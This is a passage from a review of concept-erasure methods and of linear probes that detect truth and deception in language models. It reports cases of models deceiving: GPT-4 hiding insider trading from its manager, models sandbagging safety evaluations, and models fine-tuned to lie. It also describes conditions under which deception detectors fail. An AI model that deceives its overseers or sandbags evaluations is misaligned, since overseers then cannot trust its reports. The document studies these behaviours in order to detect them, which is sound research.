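A linear projection can also stop nonlinear classifiers from telling classes apart if it makes the classes' whole distributions match, not just their means. Projecting the four points onto the x₁ axis puts one point of each class at 1 and one at −1, so no classifier can separate the classes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that trains projections to do this. LEOPARD keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with the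 kernel it uses, is zero only when the distributions are identical. A "cascaded" version first removes the difference of means with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

The cascaded version nearly hid gender in biographies from a neural network, but it also made profession harder to predict. When it kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, with chance at 53.5%, while accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. It did less damage to word vectors. With 125 dimensions left, accuracy on gender was 51.8%, and the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Race in tweets was harder to remove. With only 15 dimensions left, a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, down from 88.0%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

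Two newer methods try to limit this kind of damage. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an encoder trained to minimize the statistical dependence between the edited hidden states and the unwanted attribute while maximizing the states' dependence on a task label. A kernel-based measure captures nonlinear dependence in both cases. Because the two goals compete, Obliviator works in many small rounds.

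*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) follows the gradient of a neural probe, much like IGBP, but moves each hidden state only in directions along which nearby unedited hidden states vary. It also limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. This is meant to keep the hidden states looking natural, which should preserve more of their other information. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes two directions in which the classes' covariances differ.

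Avitan and colleagues tested the erasers on gender, sycophancy and safety labels in each of 13 language models, for a total of 39 settings. The table shows how much more accurate a newly trained neural probe was than always guessing the most common label. Each eraser could lower accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession, by at most five percentage points. The averages exclude the few settings where some methods exceeded that limit.

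| Eraser | Average accuracy above baseline | Settings within half a point of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy. The biggest difference was on gender, where MANCE++ reached the baseline in 12 of 13 models and Obliviator in none. These results probably make the iterative methods look somewhat better than they are, because Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best step on the same test data they used to report its leakage. They also give inconsistent counts of the settings in which Obliviator stayed within the limit, with 13 in one table and 39 in another. They describe their results as measurements with a fixed type of probe, not guarantees.

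### A linear classifier with several outputs

A linear classifier with several outputs can bring back a linearly erased concept, because it usually picks the largest output and that step is not linear. Each output is a weighted sum of the edited coordinates, so no single output predicts the concept with a lower convex loss than a constant.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrate this with four outputs whose weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The largest output shows which corner a point is in. A second linear classifier that receives only the name of the corner can then assign two corners to class A and the other two to class B without error. They prove that the same method works whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one class, if the first classifier has enough outputs.

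This is consistent with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything. The inequality applies to mutual information, and the four points contained full information about their class all along. It does not generally apply to the information that linear classifiers can extract, because processing can turn nonlinear information into a linear form.

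A classifier with only two possible outputs is safer, because a second classifier that takes its output can only copy, reverse or ignore it. The two together are then equivalent to a single thresholded line, so if no such line predicts gender, the pair cannot predict it either.

Suppose a dataset has equally many women and men, and a linear classifier predicts "nurse" for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Guessing "woman" whenever it predicts "nurse", and "man" otherwise, would identify gender with 60% accuracy. If no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy, the two rates can differ by at most 2ε.

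LEACE does not provide this protection, because it guards against convex losses, not thresholded lines. The proof that binary classifiers are safe uses classifiers that can output only two fixed probabilities. With the four points, the output of the classifier that gets three right carries 0.31 of a possible 1 bit of information about the class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested these results on BERT's hidden states for the biographies, after erasing gender with RLACE. Classifiers trained to separate two professions leaked little about gender on average, across 15 random pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained classifiers whose labels served only to reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. This is a worst case, and an ordinary profession classifier might leak much less. Still, a language model's output layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so it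 might still be able to use an erased concept even though it is linear. Earlier work on INLP had assumed that a linear layer could not.

### Leaks within groups

In the invented example of nurses and surgeons, gender was hidden across the whole dataset but still readable within one profession. He and colleagues show that this can happen even when the concept and the task label are independent. In the four-point example, projecting onto the x₁ axis hides the class from anyone who sees only x₁. But someone who also knows x₂, which is the task label here, can recover the class, because among the points with x₂ = 1, A has x₁ = 1 and B has x₁ = −1.

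If the erased concept is correlated with the task label, LEACE cannot keep the task readable without leaving some of the concept linearly readable within each task class. This helped explain the rebound in the TPR gap for the biographies. The size of the leak depends on the correlation. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and that the difference between women and men is the same in both professions. LEACE then has to leave the women in each profession further than the men in the direction from nurses to surgeons, by 0.6 of the distance between nurses and surgeons of the same gender. A linear classifier will therefore tend to mistake female nurses for surgeons.

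Something similar happened with chest X-rays. He and colleagues used 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the task and the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, as the private attribute. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They erased the tube from the hidden states of a medical image model, using LEACE and their own variant, TC-LEACE. The table gives AUROCs on new patients:

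| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. Attackers that were not given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But attackers that were given it could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Much of this remaining signal is nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached only 0.606.

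The linear probe got worse mainly at detecting pneumothorax in treated patients. Its AUROC for distinguishing a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For an untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Pneumothorax is far more common in patients with tubes, but linear guardedness requires patients with and without tubes to have the same average diagnostic score, so the scores of patients with tubes have to drop.

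TC-LEACE removes the directions along which patients with and without tubes differ within each diagnosis group, instead of the overall difference. It deliberately leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis, and it restored most of the linear probe's performance without noticeably improving the best attackers' ability to predict the tube within diagnosis groups. The linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE, perhaps because few patients had a tube but no pneumothorax, which made one of the directions hard to estimate. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released data itself, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Some of the leakage after LEACE therefore occurs because LEACE targets the overall difference, and more data would not remove it.

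When every label is known, the smallest edit that makes the class means match is to shift each class by a fixed amount. Across three image models, this raised a neural attacker's AUROC within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no edit. The average difference between patients with and without tubes is largely the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs, so subtracting it from the representation of a patient with a tube moves that patient away from others with the same diagnosis.

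These results come from one pair of attributes. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs. After LEACE, attackers scored between 0.86 and 0.90 within groups, depending on the image model. But neural attackers without access to the task label scored about as high, so most of this was ordinary nonlinear leakage. The difference between the two kinds of attacker grew with the correlation between the attributes, which was weak for most pairs.

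### The limits of perfect erasure

If an eraser removes every trace of a concept, there is a limit to how much else it can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives this limit with information theory. Let X be the original hidden state, X′ the edited one and Z the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as I(X′; Z) = 0, which means that no classifier of any kind can learn anything about Z from X′ alone. Since X′ is computed from X without using Z,

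I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z) = I(X′; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

The edited hidden state can therefore keep at most the information in X that remains once Z is known. The four points contain two bits of information, one of which is the class, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. Projecting onto the x₁ axis reaches that limit.

The limit is easy to reach here because the two classes have the same probabilities. The paper gives an eraser that reaches it whenever the classes' distributions are identical up to relabelling, since it can then map each class one-to-one onto the same set of outputs.

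Suppose class A has two equally likely points, and class B has two points with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. To give both classes the same 50–50 output, the eraser must send B's common point to the first output 5/9 of the time and to the second 4/9 of the time, and always send B's rare point to the second. This hides the class perfectly but makes B's two points harder to tell apart. Finding the best randomized map is hard in general, and part of the calculation is NP-hard even when the output distribution is fixed, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. Finding the best output distribution remains an open problem.

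The theory assumes a finite set of possible hidden states, none of which occurs in more than one class. That is reasonable for a fixed list of word vectors, but a language model can produce a new hidden state for every text, so researchers have to estimate the distributions from samples. Mutual information also does not account for geometry. If all points are equally likely, any one-to-one map onto the shared outputs reaches the limit, even one that places "nurse" next to "gravel". The outputs would still contain the information, but a network trained on the original vectors could not use it.

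### Whether anything reads the residue

Information that survives linear erasure may matter little, because a concept can influence a model's output only if later layers can extract it from the hidden states. *LEACE* suggests that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for deep networks, because interpretability research has found it useful to describe them as storing features in linear subspaces.

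This is most plausible when the rest of the network stays frozen. Its later layers were trained on unedited hidden states, where the concept was linearly decodable, so training put little pressure on them to decode the information LEACE leaves behind. The biography results provide some support, since the TPR gap rebounded after LEACE only when the profession classifier was refitted.

However, freezing the network does not guarantee safety. A probe found that the next attention step in the astronomy model turned the remaining information back into a strong linear signal, although this does not show that the model used the signal. Every layer of a typical language model also contains a small neural network, and similar networks, trained as classifiers, recovered gender from the biographies with over 95% accuracy after INLP and RLACE.

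The argument does not apply when an outsider chooses the classifier. Someone who receives a hospital's hidden states can train any probe on them, whatever the original model would have used. A researcher looking for deception has the same freedom, so a trace that the model does not use could still be useful for monitoring. But a more flexible probe can also more easily fit quirks of its training data. This apparently happened with the attackers that recognized age in one collection of tweets but failed on blogs.

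## Truth directions and deception probes (2022–2025)

Training an ordinary truth probe requires statements already labeled true or false. Simple factual statements are easy to label, but people would most like to check a model on questions they can't answer themselves. The search for a truth direction therefore began with an attempt to find one without labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied instead on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a yes–no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's hidden state at the last token of each.

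The two hidden states differ in whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No" and in whether it is true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. This is a form of concept erasure, because giving both groups the same mean linearly guards the "Yes"/"No" label.

A linear probe then converts the two states into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

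(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This is also true of a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the second term penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Outputting 0.5 twice gives a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

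Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The most interesting test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to detect something that the misleading prompt had not changed. But this result depends largely on UnifiedQA, because the prompt did not mislead most of the other models. On GPT-J, the only model tested with the decoder-only design that later became standard, CCS reached just 61.7%.

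Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple facts and their negations, using the 2023 model LLaMA 30B. The probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the means was supposed to prevent this, but it may have failed partly because the probe behind these figures was a small neural network rather than a linear one.

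They also doubted that better normalization would solve the problem. The loss rewards any property that holds for exactly one member of each pair, and "most people believe this" fits almost as well as "this is true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once CCS has removed the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

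### Labelled facts and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to using labeled data. They expected a model to represent whether a statement is true because that affects what text is likely to follow. For example, a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to mention that this is an old misconception. A model can still produce false sentences because it generates one word at a time and doesn't revise earlier words. GPT-4, after writing "Pluto is the smallest", continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

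Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on language models' activations for sentences from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about a single topic. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on BERT's representations.

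Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and then inserted "not" into the test sentences. About half of the new sentences were true.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

In the last column, the training data also included negated sentences about companies and the original, positive versions of the test facts, but the probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that matches truth only in the training sentences, and listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More varied training data would rule out some of these but not all, because people can only label sentences whose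 truth is clear to them.

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50%, because it suggests that the probe's feature points the wrong way in many negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark proposed close association as a candidate for this feature. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so the association is present in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China." LLaMA-2-70B's sentence probabilities show how strong this confound can be. The correlation between a sentence's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country and −0.63 for the negated versions.

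Training probes on statements together with their opposites kept association from predicting the label and improved transfer, even between very different kinds of sentence. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the models' hidden states contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

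Marks and Tegmark also tested whether they could change how the model labeled statements by adding each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model responds to the altered statement as it would to a genuine example of the opposite kind. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 for turning false into true in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS, although all three classified statements about equally accurately. But the difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 despite predicting truth poorly, so a direction can change whether a model labels statements true or false without being a truth direction.

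### When the probe and the model disagree

Truth probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models "know" better than they say. Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation by sorting disagreements between probe and model into three categories. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model are each better on different questions. The third category, which they called "deception" in quotation marks, covers cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They considered this necessary but not sufficient for lying.

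For GPT-J, the probe's advantage was 0.7 percentage points on general yes–no questions, 4.5 on science questions, and over 20 on CREAK, a set of factual claims on which the model's own answers were barely better than chance. CREAK was also the dataset where "deception" was common, but the probe also made many confident errors there.

Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. When a probe gave an answer 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time, while the model's own probabilities often didn't match its accuracy. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had seen none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its own answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe's on science and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. On the general questions, the probe was still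 1.7 points more accurate. So most of the gap in these small, older models can be explained without assuming any hidden intent to mislead. A later model that deceives strategically could behave differently.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the hidden state of a statement from dataset i as

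μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the average hidden state for that dataset. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

Suppose that someone trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. True and false statements then differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe reads along t_G + t_P. Negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P), and the signal that the probe picks up from them is proportional to

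(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P have the same length, the formula gives zero and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe gets them backwards, which would account for accuracies as low as 37%. The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations. In middle layers the two directions of separation were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. One would expect this pattern if t_G grew relative to t_P from layer to layer.

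With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel and the difference of means is 2t_G. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from such balanced data and tested them on held-out topics. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G classified both kinds of statement well, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements and almost always wrong for negated ones. Over a balanced mixture, t_P would therefore seem to contain no information about truth, like the coordinate that revealed gender only among the nurses.

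Their detector, TTPD, reads a statement's position along t_G and along a separate direction for polarity. They compared it with logistic regression and CCS:

| Test data | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, logistic regression did just as well once its training data was balanced. The last row comes from 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent who needs a sale is asked about a house with hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues let the model reply, sorted the replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. They reported 95% in the preprint but 82% in the abstract of the conference version, which is 11% better than an earlier approach.

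After the two directions were projected out of the training data, another direction could still separate true from false statements about cities. When trained only on affirmative and negated statements, this direction failed to generalize, which suggests that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. Adding sentences with "and" to the training data restored some transfer, so there may be further general structure too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in 16 models, separate probes for "is true" and "is false" did not learn exactly opposite directions. The directions would be opposite if a single axis ran from false to true.

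Probes are also sensitive to context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that surrounding sentences irrelevant to a claim's truth often changed the probe's output. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned Bürger and colleagues' statements into short conversations. Probes trained on single statements transferred well if the conversation ended with the lie. If small talk followed the lie, they transferred very poorly, and so did TTPD.

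Transfer improved greatly when Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies. A phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. Both language models had only eight billion parameters. The method also centred each dataset separately, which a monitor could not do with a single conversation.

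### Probes for the intention to deceive

A truth probe does not look for deception directly, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) therefore changed what the labels meant. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe, which they reused:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
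2. Put it in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the hidden states at each token of the statement, except for the last five.
4. Train logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had received.

Both members of a pair contain the same statement, so its truth cannot help the probe. As a further precaution, the last five tokens are left out. The probe receives "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, and can use only what the instruction changed in the model. Natarajan and colleagues score a whole response by averaging over its tokens.

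The test scenarios were much more complex than the training sentences. In the insider trading scenario, a model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip, trades on it and has to explain the trade to its manager. When other researchers first ran this scenario with GPT-4, the model claimed to have relied on market analysis. Other tests covered role-play and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probe, a linear classifier trained on simple facts, transferred well to these scenarios, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

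The result is weaker at a fixed threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses when it flagged 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%, though the AUROC stayed the same. If ten in ten thousand responses were deceptive, the probe would flag about 107 responses, and only about seven of those would be deceptive.

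The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues report that follow-up work found such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, perhaps because they partly detect the difference between recalling facts and making things up. That would be unsurprising here, since both of the probe's training instructions begin with "Pretend".

Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. They also tried 23 other pairs of instructions, most of them written for a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table gives AUROCs on five of the datasets:

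| Test data | Default instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told when asked to lie in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original probe had done well on sandbagging, but that success did not carry over to this model. On known facts, the probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies more than half the time, a reversal like the one that "not" had caused in the truth probes. The second column is a best case, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the instructions for each dataset after seeing the test results. When they used a validation set to choose one pair of instructions for all the datasets, the mean AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

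Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. Probes trained on part of a test dataset and scored on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear signal was therefore almost always available, although each of these probes may have learned only the quirks of one scenario.

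### Liars' Bench

Most early tests of deception probes used models that had been told to lie or given an obvious reason to. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, adds models that learned to lie through fine-tuning. Natarajan and colleagues count six scenarios in the benchmark, including misrepresentation, strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. In one scenario, the model has to convince someone of a falsehood to win a game, and another uses a model trained to hide what it has been taught about the user's gender.

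Kretschmar and colleagues tested deception probes and also a detector that needs no hidden states. That detector asks the model unrelated yes–no questions after a suspected lie and classifies the probabilities of its answers. In earlier work, it had reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal. On Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues report, both kinds of detector had close to chance balanced accuracy in many settings. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.)

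Detectors seem to fail most sharply on lies that models were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted and trained lies in recent Qwen models, using the same two kinds of detector and a new probe applied to the model's state after it is asked whether it has just lied. On prompted lies, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models trained to lie, the two older detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and the new probe scored 0.65. Weak base models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the detectors had worked on the same base models when the lies were prompted. Across 31 models, the detectors also tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models.

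A low score on a trained model is still hard to interpret, because the model may not believe that its statement is false. Kretschmar and colleagues checked the beliefs of their Liars' Bench models, but Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled examples in one scenario and gave the gender models a harder test. A model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The Liars' Bench models made such choices much less consistently than the ones Cooney and colleagues trained, so some of the statements counted as missed lies may not have been lies.

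### The parallel with 2016

The gender direction from 2016 worked well on analogies to "she" and "he", but Gonen and Goldberg still found gender in the similarities between words that no one had paired. Truth probes also worked on some tests and failed on others. A direction learned from affirmative sentences worked on new topics but failed on sentences containing "not". Another, learned from single statements, failed when small talk followed the lie. A third, learned from instructions to deceive, missed lies that came from training.

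The repairs were also similar. Bürger and colleagues balanced affirmative and negated statements, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained their gender classifiers within one profession at a time, for much the same reason: to keep a known second property from being mistaken for the concept. This works once someone has noticed and labelled the property. Negation was easy to notice because it appears as a word in the sentence. The difference between a lie a model was told to tell and one it learned in training may not be visible in the text.

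## Erasure methods applied to truth and deception (2023–2026)

From 2023 on, researchers applied the erasers built for gender and race to truth and deception. They used them to find the layers that carry truth, count the directions along which a probe can read deception, or separate directions that work for every kind of falsehood from those that work for only one. These aims are closer to amnesic probing than to debiasing, since the researchers did not want to get rid of truth or deception. The results raise the same questions about collateral damage and correlated labels.

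### Erasing truth in a model told to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) studied how LLaMA-2-70b-chat lies when instructed to. They took simple true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and kept only those that a smaller Llama model judged correctly with high confidence, so that wrong answers would probably not come from ignorance. The model labelled 96% of the scientific statements correctly with an ordinary system prompt, but only 4% with a prompt that called it lying and deceitful. It must have worked out the right answers first to be wrong so consistently.

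Campbell and colleagues trained truth probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were still up to 90% accurate when the model was lying. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10%, so they classified true statements as false. The researchers suggest that the lying model first estimates a statement's truth and then reverses this representation between layers 19 and 23.

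Next they copied attention outputs from an honest run into a lying run, five layers at a time. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of just 46 heads in those layers worked better, reaching 83% on scientific statements.

The erasure experiment applied oracle LEACE to the last 15 tokens, again five layers at a time. Oracle LEACE is the version for inputs with known labels, and it shifts each class by a fixed amount. For most ranges of layers, erasure made no noticeable difference to accuracy. The largest changes came from erasing at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29.

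The workshop abstract of *Localizing Lying in Llama* counts erasure as a third independent method that finds the same five layers. This is generous, since erasure also picked out a second range of layers. The experiment also confounds a statement's truth with the model's answer. The honest model answers "True" to true statements and the lying model answers "False" to them, so within either run a statement's truth almost determines the answer, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments with κ close to 1. Erasing either the truth or the answer will therefore damage the other, and we cannot tell from a change in accuracy whether a layer represents the statement's truth or the model's upcoming answer.

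Campbell and colleagues do not establish which of these the model reverses, but they found that attention before layer 40 contributes very little directly to the final choice between "True" and "False", which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely. The absence of an effect in other layers is also weak evidence, because the eraser did not modify earlier tokens, and later layers could have copied information about truth back from them.

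### Counting deception directions

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used INLP to count the directions that encode deception. Six language models (four from the Qwen 2.5 family and two DeepSeek reasoning models) wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions on subjects such as philosophy, marketing and nutrition. A separate model screened the arguments, partly to check that each one defended its assigned answer. Arguments for wrong answers counted as deceptive, and a logistic probe classified each argument from the hidden state at its last token.

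The probes worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. They stayed below 70% accuracy in the smallest models but reached about 80% in the larger Qwen models and 90% in the larger DeepSeek model. INLP took about 20 rounds to reduce accuracy to chance in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one and the larger DeepSeek model. Boxo and colleagues interpret the number of rounds as a count of deception-related directions, and suspect that more capable models will have even more.

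INLP cannot show that the probes had learned deception rather than some correlated feature, although Boxo and colleagues also present it as a check for this. If arguments for wrong answers tended to be vaguer, for example, the probe in every round could use vagueness. The dataset makes the problem worse because every deceptive argument defends a wrong answer and every honest one defends a right answer, so a probe that only recognised wrong answers would do just as well. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture real deception.

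As with gender, the number of INLP rounds is weak evidence of how many features the models use. Larger models may need more rounds simply because their probes start at higher accuracy and their hidden states have more dimensions.

A 2023 blog post by Fabien Roger, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had already shown the problem for truth. Roger trained CCS probes repeatedly, making each one orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On the question-answering model UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy had fallen only slightly after 20 rounds. When he instead projected out the difference of means, that single projection reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

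An example from the discussion under the post shows how both results can hold. In a space with 100 coordinates, all the true statements are at the point (1, …, 1) and all the false ones are at (−1, …, −1). Each coordinate alone classifies every statement correctly, so there are 100 orthogonal directions with perfect accuracy. But all the points lie on one line, and projecting out that line makes the true and false statements indistinguishable. The commenters argued at some length about whether this counts as one feature or a hundred copies of it, which is partly a matter of definition.

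Roger also tried probes with random, untrained weights. Their accuracy was surprisingly high, partly because the standard CCS evaluation reverses a probe's answers when the probe scores below 50%. He recommended random probes as a baseline for future work. If many random directions beat chance, finding another orthogonal direction that beats chance is unsurprising.

### INLP on Liars' Bench

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven kinds of probe, including INLP, on existing benchmark data plus 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1, first at a layer 20% of the way through the network, then at one 66% through. For the last column, they trained a new probe on half of each test set, using hidden states recorded after asking the model whether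 it had just been deceptive.

| Type of lie | Logistic regression | INLP | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood in a game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

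INLP scored almost the same as logistic regression throughout. Moustafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the deception signal is partly distributed, because it did not collapse when they projected out directions. But the paper does not state how many rounds they ran. The first INLP probe is an ordinary linear classifier, so the scores should be nearly identical if they removed no directions or only a few out of thousands. Without that number, we can't tell from the comparison how widely the signal is spread.

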